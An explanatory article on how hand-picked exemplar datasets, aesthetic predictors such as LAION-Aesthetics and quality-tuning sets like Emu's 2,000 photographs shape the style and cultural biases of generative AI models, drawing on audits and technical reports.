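# How hand-picked example datasets shape the taste and values of generative AI models

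## What an exemplar dataset is and how it steers a model

Generative AI models learn to produce images or text by training on very large collections of them. Developers also put together exemplar sets, which are much smaller collections that show what good output looks like, such as a few thousand admired photographs or a set of well-written answers to questions. They use these sets to decide which training data to keep, to adjust models after the main round of training, and to score what the models produce. The taste and norms of whoever picks the examples, or writes the rules for picking them, can then shape pictures and prose for everyone who uses the model.

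### The pool and the exemplar set

The pool is the larger body of material that training data come from. For text models, much of it usually comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion added each month. Its contents depend on what people published and what a crawling program could reach, not on anyone choosing pages one by one.

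Each item in an exemplar set is there because somebody judged it good or trusted its source, such as an encyclopedia or a site for professional photographers. Developers treat the set as a standard for other material or for the model's own output, which distinguishes it from other datasets. Size is a poor way to tell them apart, since some exemplar sets contain many millions of items.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model works through a huge selection from the pool. Language models learn by predicting the next word, and most image models learn by removing noise from pictures. In fine-tuning, developers train the same model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning can strongly affect the model's default output, meaning what it produces when the user has not specified a style.

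An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent an image or a text. Similar items get similar numbers, so a program can compare them. An annotator is a person who rates, selects or writes examples for a dataset. For example, annotators for the Arabic language model in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) marked texts 1 for high quality or 0 for low quality. The developers then checked how well their automatic filters agreed with these marks.

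### Exemplars as a pattern for filtering

A quality filter is a program that scores every item in the pool and keeps those that score above a threshold. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune et al., 2025) describes the usual method for text. The developer turns documents into embeddings, draws equal numbers from the exemplar set and the pool, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart, with the exemplars as "positives". The classifier then gives each document in the pool a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the document is to belong to the exemplar set. The developer keeps the highest-scoring documents.

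Practitioners often call that number the document's quality, but it measures something narrower. Write e(x) for how common documents like x are in the exemplar set, and p(x) for how common they are in the pool. An ideal classifier gives

s(x) = e(x) / (e(x) + p(x)).

A document therefore scores well if text like it is common among the exemplars and rare in the pool. If the exemplars are encyclopedia articles, a sentence that could appear anywhere on the web adds little to a document's score, and features distinctive of encyclopedia prose add a lot.

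Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on increasingly selective slices of a web pool and tested them on school science questions. Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. Yet for most exemplar sets, the models eventually got worse at predicting the exemplars themselves, so the filter was not simply selecting text that resembled them. In another experiment, the researchers filtered the pool once to make a large "high-quality" set, then used that set as the exemplars for a second, much stricter pass. A model trained on the second selection reached 53.8 percent accuracy, against 50.1 percent for a model trained on the large set. They concluded that such filters work largely by removing bad material, and that the "quality" they select for is closely related to similarity of style or subject.

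Some developers choose the positive examples by testing them rather than by taste. *MiniCPM4* (2025) tested many candidate sets and kept those that measurably improved a model's performance. The final list included textbook-style writing, educational materials and questions with answers. This method is more disciplined, but developers still use some judgment in choosing the tests.

For images, the usual filter is an aesthetic predictor, a model that estimates how highly people would rate a picture. The best known is the LAION-Aesthetics predictor. The scoring model doesn't have to be trained on ratings collected for this purpose, or on human judgments at all. In *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a general-purpose AI model scored pictures from 0 to 100 for composition, color and lighting, and artistic expression. The developers kept the highest-scoring 70 percent of the images that had passed earlier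 checks on text and accuracy. Any human preferences reflected in such a score come from the scoring model's own training data.

### How a small difference in score becomes a large one

Filters can change the makeup of a dataset far more than their scores would suggest. In an invented example, a pool contains equal numbers of pictures in two styles, A and B. Scores in each style follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but the average for A is half a standard deviation higher. This gap is modest, since a randomly chosen B picture outscores a randomly chosen A picture more than a third of the time.

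| Threshold | Share of A kept | Share of B kept | A to B among kept items |
|---|---|---|---|
| At A's average | 50% | 31% | about 1.6 to 1 |
| 2 standard deviations above it | 2.3% | 0.62% | about 3.7 to 1 |
| 3 standard deviations above it | 0.13% | 0.023% | about 5.8 to 1 |

The scores are the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. Style A's share grows as the threshold rises because of the shape of the bell curve. With this gap, each additional standard deviation of score multiplies the ratio of A to B at that score by about 1.65. A developer who keeps only the highest-scoring pictures from a large pool will therefore get mostly style A, even though the predictor scores it only slightly higher on average. Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, especially at the extremes, so the exact ratios are only illustrative.

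Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, found a milder version of this in practice. They audited a filter that keeps the top 30 percent of a web image pool, scored by how well each picture matches its caption, so it does not measure taste directly. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single detected face, those that software labeled male passed only 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labeled female. The pool already held 42.1 percent more pictures labeled male than female, and filtering raised that to 63.9 percent. Hong and colleagues acknowledged that such labels are crude, but a second labeling method found a difference in the same direction.

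### Exemplars as examples to imitate

In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model directly on the exemplars, and each training step makes similar outputs more likely. For language models, the exemplars are often demonstrations, which are answers that someone wrote or chose for the model to imitate. For image models, they are pictures with captions.

The criteria for including images in these sets can be quite specific. The fine-tuning set in *SeFi-Image* (2026) holds around 650,000 images, and each had to have strong aesthetic quality, clear composition and a well-defined subject. The last requirement favors portraits and product shots over abstract paintings and crowded streets. *Alchemist* (2025), a project that turned public images into training data, used a filter that favored coherent palettes, sharp focus on the main subject and satisfying composition over the look of amateur photography.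 The filter also excluded minimalistic images. These preferences are all reasonable, but another art director could reasonably choose others.

*Fine-T2I* (2026) calls the curation of "high-quality" real images "inherently ambiguous" and warns that automatic scorers can misjudge professional photography. The dataset therefore draws its real images from platforms where people had already exercised aesthetic judgment. These images still went through an automatic aesthetic predictor with a cutoff of 6.5, which left about 168,000.

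### Exemplars as preferred items

Exemplars can also come in pairs. Annotators choose the better of two outputs for the same request. Developers train a reward model on many such choices to score the preferred output higher, then adjust the generative model so that its outputs score well. The preferred output only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be poor. The reward model can also score outputs that no annotator has seen, so a limited number of choices can influence everything the generative model makes.

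Developers can replace the annotators here too, with an AI judge and written instructions. Microsoft's image model in *Mage-Flow* (2026) combined this kind of training with other routes. The developers started with roughly 10 billion pairs of images and captions and kept about 1.3 billion. They dropped blurry, watermarked and near-monochrome pictures, and the last of these rules would exclude a good deal of black-and-white photography. As pre-training moved to higher resolutions, they raised the minimum aesthetic score from 4.5 to 5.5 and then to 6.0. They then fine-tuned the model on 150 million images with a minimum score of 6.5, using the same predictor and cutoff as *Fine-T2I*. Finally, an AI judge graded the model's own pictures. For about 4,000 of the prompts, it followed a written rubric on matters such as lighting, composition and color harmony.

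A preference for one look can enter at each stage, and each stage starts from a model or dataset that the previous one shaped.

### What "values" covers

The values a model learns from an exemplar dataset are broader than moral views. They include taste, such as a tendency toward saturated color or shallow focus, and subject matter, since a set of attractive landscapes and portraits teaches little about diagrams or cluttered rooms. In text, they include tone and level of formality. They also include assumptions about whose life looks normal, which affect how a model depicts a kitchen or a wedding when the user gives no further details.

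Developers may never make a decision about the last of these. In the audit by Hong and colleagues, 48 percent of the items with English captions passed the filter, compared with 30 percent of the whole pool, and web domains from Western countries passed more often than others. The filter's designers had chosen its threshold for performance on standard tests, and the tilt towards the West was a side effect.

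### Two ways in which the source is hidden

A user who sees the result usually cannot trace it to anyone's choice, often because the company has not disclosed what it did. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators, including how they process their data and what instructions they give to people who write training data. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about. Midjourney, known for its image generator, scored 14. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, because 55 of the indicators were new and the index covered some companies for the first time, but this does less to explain why the average was so low.

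In other cases the developer describes the choice but calls it quality. Tencent's engineers reported in *WeLM-Image* (2026) that they cut a pool of about 5 billion images to 0.6 billion. They built their aesthetic scorer from pairwise judgments by people or models, so that it "captures our internal criteria for visually appealing and trainable images". The data section shows sample pictures from four score ranges but does not state the criteria, so readers cannot tell what the scorer favors.

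The word "quality" covers two different things. Sharpness and compression damage are technical properties that a program can measure, while artistic quality depends on subjective choices of style. *Alchemist* draws this distinction, and Albalak and colleagues likewise noted that "high-quality" is not a well-defined term for language-model training data. When a single score covers both meanings, a picture may be rejected because it is damaged or merely because its style is out of favor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, raises the question of whose taste the models represent.

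### The case for curation

Developers still have good reasons to select their data. Raw web text is full of boilerplate, error messages and abuse. Albalak and colleagues cite the Pile, a large text collection in which the most common long sequences were repeated characters such as rows of dashes, with 11 million instances. Web images bring worse problems. Hong and colleagues recount how a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset of 5 billion images and captions. The discovery led to the dataset's withdrawal in December 2023. LAION-5B had already passed a filter for how well captions matched pictures, but it needed another kind of screening too. Nobody can inspect billions of items by hand, so programs have to do most of the sorting.

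Curation also saves computing power, and tests by Nait Saada and colleagues showed that it can make models better. They advised using small, high-quality sets to filter a large pool of data rather than relying on them for pre-training, because such sets lack diversity.

These arguments are strongest for removing material that almost nobody wants, and they weaken as the filter gets stricter. There is some evidence that strict filtering can backfire. In an early experiment for *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), the model's score for rendering legible text inside pictures fell from 0.5243 to 0.1180 after the developers added one more filter to data they had already processed. They dropped the filter in favor of broad coverage. *LACON* (2026) objects to the common practice of discarding over half of the raw data before training, since models then lose exposure to rare concepts. It proposes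 keeping nearly everything and attaching the quality scores as labels, so that the model learns what both high-scoring and low-scoring images look like. For text, Albalak and colleagues pointed to several large datasets built without a quality filter, and they considered it an open question when such filters help.

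## The LAION-Aesthetics predictor and the raters behind it

One person built the LAION-Aesthetics predictor in 2022, and it became a common tool for choosing images to train generative models. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes free datasets for AI research, used it to sort the English-captioned part of its LAION-5B dataset. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an early and influential image generator, then trained their model partly on the higher-scoring images. LAION worked largely in the open, so researchers could trace the scores back to the people who supplied the ratings.

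### From picture to score

The predictor's input is an embedding from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The version LAION chose shrinks each picture to a small square and represents it with 768 numbers. Because CLIP learned to match pictures with words, these numbers capture a picture's content and style well, but fine detail less reliably.

The predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

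score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ + b.

In pyiqa, a software toolkit for measuring image quality, the predictor has five layers, but it is equivalent to a single linear layer with 768 weights and a constant. Neural networks normally have a nonlinear step between layers, which lets them learn complex patterns. The programmer has disabled those steps here, and a chain of purely linear layers gives the same result as one. The code also rescales every embedding to the same length, so the score depends only on the angle between a picture's embedding and one fixed direction.

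Such a simple scorer combines subject matter and execution into a single score. If raters tended to give landscapes higher marks than kitchens, the weights will raise the score for whatever features distinguish landscapes in CLIP's embedding, so even a dull landscape will benefit. A linear model also can't treat blur as a fault in a portrait but an asset in a picture of a racing car unless the embedding already separates the two cases.

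Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder and a high school teacher, began with a version of the predictor trained on 5,000 rated images. Schuhmann (2022) recounts in *LAION-Aesthetics* that he then gathered more ratings and tried several neural networks. Some nonlinear ones matched the raters' scores slightly better. He writes that he chose the linear model anyway because its ranking of LAION-5B looked best "in our subjective view", whereas the usual practice is to pick the model with the lowest error.

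The training target was people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" The resulting numbers have no fixed meaning outside a particular version of the predictor. With the first version, LAION found 120 million images that scored above 7. With the second, which later developers adopted, only 12 million reached 6. Schuhmann used the second version to cut the 2.37 billion English-captioned images into overlapping subsets:

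| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of the English-captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.026% |

Raising the minimum from 5 to 6 removes 98 percent of the remaining images, so small differences in score matter most there.

Before anyone scored the images for beauty, LAION had already used CLIP scores to filter LAION-5B for images that matched their captions. In *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation for the research project Knowing Machines, Buschek and Thorp found that 16 percent of the pairs lay within 0.01 of the cutoff. Raising the cutoff by that amount would have removed about 937 million pairs. OpenAI has not disclosed the data it used to train CLIP, so the influences on this filtering can't be traced back any further.

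### The images that trained Stable Diffusion

According to Schuhmann, the Stable Diffusion team used the subset with scores of 5 and above to train version 1. The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* shows that this was only part of the training. CompVis, the research group that developed the model, first trained it for 237,000 steps on the English-captioned images in general and 194,000 steps on high-resolution images, with no aesthetic cutoff in either stage.

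The next release introduced the cutoff. The *Stable Diffusion v1-2 Model Card* lists 515,000 further training steps on images that scored above 5 and passed checks for size and watermarks. For version 1.4, the developers continued from there with 225,000 steps on the subset of images scoring 5 and above, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. About 63 percent of that version's training steps therefore used aesthetically filtered images. These were the last steps, which tend to strongly influence a model's default output.

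The evidence about Midjourney is weaker. Buschek and Thorp report that the company fine-tuned its model on the 600 million images scoring 5 or more. They call this the smallest subset, but LAION published three smaller ones. Schuhmann names only the Stable Diffusion team as a user of the 600-million-image subset, and Caldas Vianna, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, also connects it with Stable Diffusion. Midjourney's use of it is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

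### Three groups of raters

In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the predictor's history from blog posts, code, data files and a ten-minute YouTube video. Schuhmann had left the video unlisted, and the researchers found the link in an old message on LAION's public chat server. They call their method trace ethnography, which means studying how people worked by examining the documents they left behind. The ratings came from three datasets.

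| | AVA | SAC | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Raters | Members of a photography contest site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Type of image | Photographs | AI-generated pictures | Logos from the web |

AVA, short for Aesthetic Visual Analysis, is the oldest dataset. Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin (2012) collected its photographs and votes from DPChallenge, an English-language site where photographers compete on set themes and score one another's entries. Hobbyists and professionals cast between 78 and 549 votes on each photograph. Buschek and Thorp looked up the site's 50 most active reviewers, who had together submitted more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95 percent lived in the United States, Canada or Europe.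 Most of the group were middle-aged enthusiasts from small American cities.

AVA's voters have similar backgrounds, but no individual has much influence on the dataset. It contains about 54 million votes, and the top 50 reviewers could account for at most 14 percent of them, probably less, since the site's totals may include votes cast after 2012. Buschek and Thorp, who single out a 65-year-old mechanical engineer in Wisconsin, go too far for AVA when they conclude that a very small group can have an outsized influence on what counts as appealing.

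The argument fits the second dataset, Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC), much better. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, created it with a chat program that let volunteers generate and rate pictures. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4 percent of the ratings. Pressman warned in the documentation that participants were mostly western AI developers and enthusiasts, whose feedback would lean toward "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric" tastes.

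The quality of the pictures may also have influenced the ratings. JD-P writes in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot* that the tool that enlarged them typically produced "horribly artifacted upscales, often ruining the image". Volunteers who saw many broken pictures had good reason to rate clean ones highly. Some of the pictures also came from an early version of Stable Diffusion, so the preferences of people using that model helped select the training images for its first public versions.

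LAION-Logos was meant to improve the scoring of images that contain text. It is the smallest source and has almost no documentation. The published data file, *aesthetic-logo-ratings*, lists 18 usernames and has two kinds of marks for each logo, one for professionalism and one for preference. Some marks are −1, on a scale that should start at 1. A −1 may mean that the rater skipped the image, but the file's averages count it as a real score. One logo with preference marks of 3, 4, −1 and −1 has an average of 1.25. The file doesn't show whether Schuhmann corrected this before training.

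### How much each rater counted

Schuhmann also chose the balance between the datasets by eye. In the video, he said that, to his taste, it worked best to have "every dataset once in the training data". Including each dataset once would give each image equal weight, so AVA, which has the most images, would count the most. Taylor and colleagues instead take him to mean that he weighted the datasets equally.

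Weighting each image equally still favored the AI enthusiasts. A SAC picture rated by one person counted as much as an AVA photograph whose score averaged the votes of 210 people. A single SAC rating had roughly 175 times the influence of a single AVA vote. At most 312 people supplied the ratings for 40 percent of the training images.

The sources disagree on several of the underlying figures:

- Schuhmann's 2022 announcement gives LAION-Logos 15,000 images, and Buschek and Thorp repeat this. The published file has about 26,700 rows, which agrees with the count by Taylor and colleagues. The dataset may have grown after the announcement, or Schuhmann may have left out unusable rows. With the lower figure, AVA's share of the training images rises only from 60 to 61 percent.
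- Buschek and Thorp describe SAC's 176,000 items as top-scoring images. Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, gives 176,000 as the number of ratings, for a collection of 238,000 pictures. Taylor and colleagues' figures, 146,372 rated images with 1.2 ratings each, agree with Biderman's.
- Taylor and colleagues write that "a single person" chose a majority of the ratings in SAC and LAION-Logos. They refer to a table in which the median image in both datasets has one rating, so they probably mean that most images had only one rater.

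The last remark could still be literally true of LAION-Logos. One username appears in every row at the start of the published file. Those rows are not a random sample, but if that person rated every logo, they would have supplied about two thirds of all the ratings.

### What an average leaves out

DPChallenge voters judged each photograph as an entry in a themed contest. A vote in the "Skyscape" contest partly reflects how well the picture fits the theme, and scores from different contests are not directly comparable. Contest averages generally fell near the middle of the scale. Murray and colleagues found that contests on gloomy or quiet themes had the lowest averages, with "At Rest" at 4.75, "Despair" at 4.79 and "Fear" at 4.80.

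Even gaps this small could matter, because predicted scores are close together. A quarter of the English-captioned images in LAION-5B score between 4.5 and 5. A predictor trained on the raw averages could learn to give pictures lower scores for being somber. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility but do not measure the effect.

Averages also hide disagreement. Murray and colleagues compared photographs with similar average scores and found that those with more widely spread votes tended to be edgier or more open to interpretation. One entry to a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46, with a very high variance of 5.27. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny, while others may have found it rude. The predictor's training data gave such a picture the same target as a competent but forgettable photograph that nearly everyone rated 5 or 6.

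This makes it hard for divisive pictures to pass a high cutoff. If half the voters give a picture 10 and the other half give it 2, it averages 6 and misses a cutoff of 6.5, while a picture that everybody gives 7 passes. Schuhmann's training method used only the average, although Murray and colleagues had published the full distribution of votes for each photograph, along with its contest, because they thought earlier researchers had taken such scores for granted.

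### The audit

Taylor and colleagues also examined the scores themselves in three image collections. The largest was the LAION subset of 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5. The others were 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose images are mainly western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. In each collection, they looked at which images scored 6.5 or more, a cutoff researchers often use to define high quality.

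Only 177 of the museum images reached it, or about one in 1,400. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors and 15 photographs. Two Japanese printmakers of the nineteenth century, Hokusai and Hiroshige, accounted for 55 of the 177. None came from the museum's African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian collections. These are the results for some of the departments:

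| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.41 | 15 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| Arms and Armor | 7,260 | 4.82 | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
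| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.30 | 0 |

In WikiArt, 11.7 percent of cityscapes, 4.9 percent of portraits and 3.8 percent of landscapes reached the 6.5 cutoff, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. Individual artists differed even more. Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, had 208 of 214 works above the cutoff, and Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar subjects, had 168 of 170, while Picasso had 1 of 762.

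Paintings by Cortès and Blanchard may explain why cityscapes scored so well. If WikiArt files all their paintings under that genre, they painted 376 of the 539 cityscapes that reached 6.5. Only about 4 percent of the other cityscapes scored that high, about the same share as landscapes. In that case, the predictor gives high scores to one kind of street scene rather than to pictures of cities in general.

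For the LAION images, Taylor and colleagues searched the captions for words that refer to groups of people. They measured how much more or less often images with each word appeared in the 6.5 subset than chance would predict. The measure, pointwise mutual information, is

PMI = log( P(kept | word) / P(kept) ),

so a positive value means that images with the word survive more often than average. Images whose captions mentioned women did so, while the filter disproportionately removed those that mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people. Captions that mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians also had an advantage over those that mentioned Jews or Muslims. Asian and African terms did better than Latino, Caucasian or European ones.

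These are relative rates. The 6.5 subset contains about one in 1,900 images that scored at least 4.5. Even if a word doubled an image's chances of inclusion, the filter would still discard more than 99.8 percent of images with that word.

### How well the evidence supports a cultural bias

The museum results suggest a preference for western and Japanese art, but they don't separate the effect of culture from that of medium. A photograph of a bowl or statue against a plain background differs from a reproduction of a painting in ways unrelated to where the object was made. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern. Greek and Roman art, the traditional foundation of the western canon, had the lowest median of any department, and medieval art and European armor had no high scores.

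A probable mistake in the published table strengthens this objection. The table lists the same median score and number of images (865) for European Sculpture and Decorative Arts as for Modern and Contemporary Art. The departments also add up to 36,844 images fewer than the stated total. If the missing images belong to the sculpture department, it has about 37,700 images, and only one of them reached 6.5. European objects would then have scored about as badly as Egyptian or Islamic ones.

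Some of the evidence does suggest that culture affected the scores. The museum's Asian department has Chinese, Korean and Indian paintings, many of them landscapes and figures, yet all the high-scoring images were by western or Japanese artists. Medium alone does not easily explain this. A firmer test would compare paintings of similar subject and format across cultures, but the audit did not do this.

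Captions are a weak guide to who appears in a picture. LAION took them from the text that websites attach to images, which Buschek and Thorp show is often written for search engines. A caption containing "men" may describe a shoe advertisement, and one containing "African" may describe a sunset over the savanna. Taylor and colleagues note that captions seldom mention when someone is white, which could distort the comparison between ethnic groups. The higher survival rate for African and Asian terms is also hard to reconcile with a simple preference for western subjects.

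*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) addresses this question more directly by auditing whether four scorers, including LAION's, treat demographic attributes as a sign of quality. Its title gives the conclusion. If that holds for LAION's predictor, pictures whose captions mention women may score well because of the kinds of picture they are, such as professionally lit portraits. The filter would still leave more of these pictures in the training data.

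The filter skews the selection at a cutoff of 5 and excludes whole categories at 6.5. The audit's most striking figures are for images scoring 6.5 or more, but Stable Diffusion's developers used a cutoff of 5. At that level, more than half of the museum's European paintings would pass, but fewer than half of its Islamic or Egyptian images would. Abstract paintings in WikiArt had a median score of 4.94, so a large share would probably pass too. The 6.5 results apply to projects that use only the highest-scoring images, for example in fine-tuning.

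The audit also measured the predictor's scores rather than the images a trained model generates. To show that the predictor changed Stable Diffusion's default output, researchers would need to train the same model with and without the filter and compare the pictures. Taylor and colleagues expect the bias to carry over but did not test this.

It is also unclear how much the raters' backgrounds caused the pattern. Taylor and colleagues point to the English-speaking photographers, the western AI enthusiasts and Schuhmann's own taste, but CLIP's training data and the large share of photographs in the ratings could have had similar effects. *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets* (Offerman, 2023) compared the predictor's scores with crowdworkers' ratings of pictures of buildings. The two partly matched, with larger differences at the extremes, and the crowdworkers' region made no difference.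 That is some evidence against a simple geographical explanation, but the samples were small, and taste in buildings may vary less than taste in art. Training the same linear model on ratings from other groups and comparing the rankings would test the effect of raters' backgrounds directly.

### The imperial, realist and male "gaze"

Taylor and colleagues interpret their findings using the art-historical idea of a gaze, the viewpoint that a picture assumes in its audience. They describe the predictor's gaze as imperial, because it ranks art by western taste, and as realist and male. They say the success of Japanese prints fits the imperial reading, since western artists have long been fascinated by an exotic idea of the East. That may be right, but it is difficult to test an interpretation with scores alone if it also explains the main exception.

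The realist reading has the most support. Abstract and cubist works scored poorly, and most of the training data is photographs. But Taylor and colleagues overstate the case slightly when they suggest that the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism". Impressionist paintings had a slightly higher median score than realist ones, and Hokusai's flat, stylized prints scored very well. Among the museum images, only 0.2 percent of those in the photography department scored at least 6.5, compared with 1.5 percent of European paintings. The scores look more like a measure of how closely a picture resembles a conventional, attractive view of a recognizable place or person.

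The claim of a male gaze has the least direct evidence. It rests on the caption results and on an argument, associated with the critic John Berger, that western art depicts women for a male spectator. The audit did not examine how the women in high-scoring pictures looked or posed. Four of the five AVA contests with the most votes per image involved nudes or lingerie, which fits the argument. This shows what drew voters' attention, but the predictor learned from average scores, so more votes would not have raised a picture's rating.

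Whichever reading is correct, Taylor and colleagues also point out that a high score can harm people by including their work or likeness in the dataset. The 25 most common web domains supply about 52 percent of the subset that starts at a score of 6.5, against 36 percent of the one that starts at 4.5. Many of the domains that rise to the top are sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. The filter therefore favors the work of people whom image generators may put out of a job.

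### Use in 2025 and 2026

LAION had not released a successor by January 2026, according to Taylor and colleagues, although Schuhmann had invited others to experiment with better models and larger sets of ratings. The predictor is still easy to obtain through pyiqa, which includes it as a ready-made measure. The aesthetic score in wibench, a benchmark for image watermarks, derives from the same code. In August 2026, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* still treated the predictor as one of four scorers worth auditing, alongside newer kinds.

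Some developers use aesthetic scores to filter training images before people choose among them by hand, while others use the scores to grade finished pictures. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 study that measured the damage from attacks on image generators by the share of generated pictures scoring above 6.5. When the same predictor selects a model's training data and later grades its output, the grade rewards the model for matching the preferences used to select that data.

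It is hard to tell how many commercial models still depend on the predictor. *Fine-T2I* and *Mage-Flow* use a cutoff of 6.5, which is comparable with LAION's only if the predictor is the same as LAION's. Stability AI named LAION's datasets as training data for its early models. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in 2024, it mentioned only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data", without describing the filter.

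## Emu and fine-tuning on 2,000 chosen photographs

Meta's 2023 image generator Emu gets much of its look from 2,000 photographs that people picked by hand. Meta's researchers first trained the model on 1.1 billion captioned images, then briefly trained it further on the chosen photographs. In *Emu*, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) call this second step quality-tuning. Unlike filtering with the LAION predictor, quality-tuning trains the model directly on the chosen examples, so a few thousand decisions can affect every picture the model makes.

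### From billions of images to 2,000

The researchers started with billions of images. Automatic filters removed offensive content and pictures with too much overlaid text, poorly matched captions or low aesthetic scores, which left a few hundred million. More filters checked size and shape, and a classifier helped balance subjects such as portraits, food, animals, landscapes and cars. The team then used "proprietary signals", such as the number of likes, to cut the pool to 200,000.

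Generalist annotators then reduced the 200,000 pictures to 20,000 by discarding poor and mediocre ones while trying not to lose good ones. Next, specialists who understood the principles of photography picked the best 2,000, and the team wrote a new caption for each.

Human annotators saw fewer than one in 5,000 of the original images. A photograph with few likes probably had little chance of reaching them, however good it was, and likes depend on the size of the photographer's audience as well as on the picture. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, but Dai and colleagues do not say where the likes came from.

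The annotators had written guidelines for photorealistic images:

- Composition should follow professional principles such as the rule of thirds, which places the subject off-center. Lopsided pictures and unflattering angles count against a photograph.
- Light should come from an angle and pick out parts of the scene. Dim, overexposed, artificial or dull lighting is a fault.
- Colors should be vibrant, with strong contrast. Annotators should avoid monochrome pictures and those in which one color dominates.
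- The background should be uncluttered without being dull. The main subject should be detailed, unobstructed and, in a portrait, fully inside the frame.
- Annotators should also ask whether the photograph tells a compelling story, and whether it is among the best they have ever seen of its subject.

Most amateur photographers would recognize this advice, but it describes only one kind of good photograph. Ansel Adams's black-and-white landscapes would fail on color, and a crowded street scene or a tightly cropped face would fail on background or framing. The rules also favor scenes of daily life in which people look their best and rooms are tidy.

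Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is "subjective and culturally dependent". They do not report how many annotators took part, where they lived or how often they disagreed. They expect the method to work for other aesthetics but tested only this one.

### Why so few photographs are enough

Their explanation is that the pre-trained model can already make beautiful pictures but does not do so reliably. Beautiful pictures share certain statistical features, and quality-tuning restricts the model to pictures that have them. In an idealized form, let A be the set of pictures with these features, and let p be the base model's probability of making picture x. The tuned model then draws from

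p(x | prompt, x in A)

instead of p(x | prompt). It still knows what a kitchen is, but of all the kitchens it could have drawn, it now draws only those in A.

The best evidence for this comes from an experiment in which the team fine-tuned Emu on smaller, random subsets of the photographs. Annotators then compared its pictures with those of SDXL, a leading public model and successor to Stable Diffusion. Some of the comparisons were ties.

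| Photographs used | Preferred Meta's model | Preferred SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 35.0% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% | 30.4% |

The first 100 photographs produced 84 percent of the total gain. A hundred pictures can't teach a model what the world looks like, so the model must have learned something simple and general from them. Quality-tuning also improved two image models with different designs, which suggests that the effect does not depend on Emu's architecture. Dai and colleagues did not report a more direct test, which would be to generate many pictures from the base model for each prompt and see whether the best of them look like Emu's.

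The photographs may not account for all of the improvement. During fine-tuning, the team also raised a setting called noise offset from 0.02 to 0.1, which they say makes high-contrast images easier to generate and so adds to their appeal. Comparing the base model with the version tuned on 100 photographs therefore measures the combined effect of the photographs and the setting. The smaller gains from 100 to 2,000 photographs are easier to attribute to the photographs themselves.

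Dai and colleagues trained Emu for at most 15,000 steps with 64 images in each, so the model could see each of the 2,000 photographs up to 480 times. They stopped while the training loss, which measures the model's error on the photographs, was still falling. They warn that training for too long on such a small set leads to overfitting, in which the model fits the set too closely and gets worse at other subjects. Because the training loss doesn't show when this happens, they found the limit by trial. Early stopping is therefore another choice about how strongly the exemplars should shape the output.

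### What the raters preferred

The main test compared Emu with its base model. Five annotators looked at each pair of pictures, one from each model, without seeing the prompt, and chose the more appealing one. On PartiPrompts, a standard set of 1,600 prompts, they preferred Emu 82.9 percent of the time and the base model 15.4 percent. On Meta's own set of 2,100 prompts, which drew on real requests from users, the figures were 91.2 and 7.9 percent. Annotators also preferred Emu to SDXL, 68.4 percent of the time on PartiPrompts and 71.3 percent on Meta's set.

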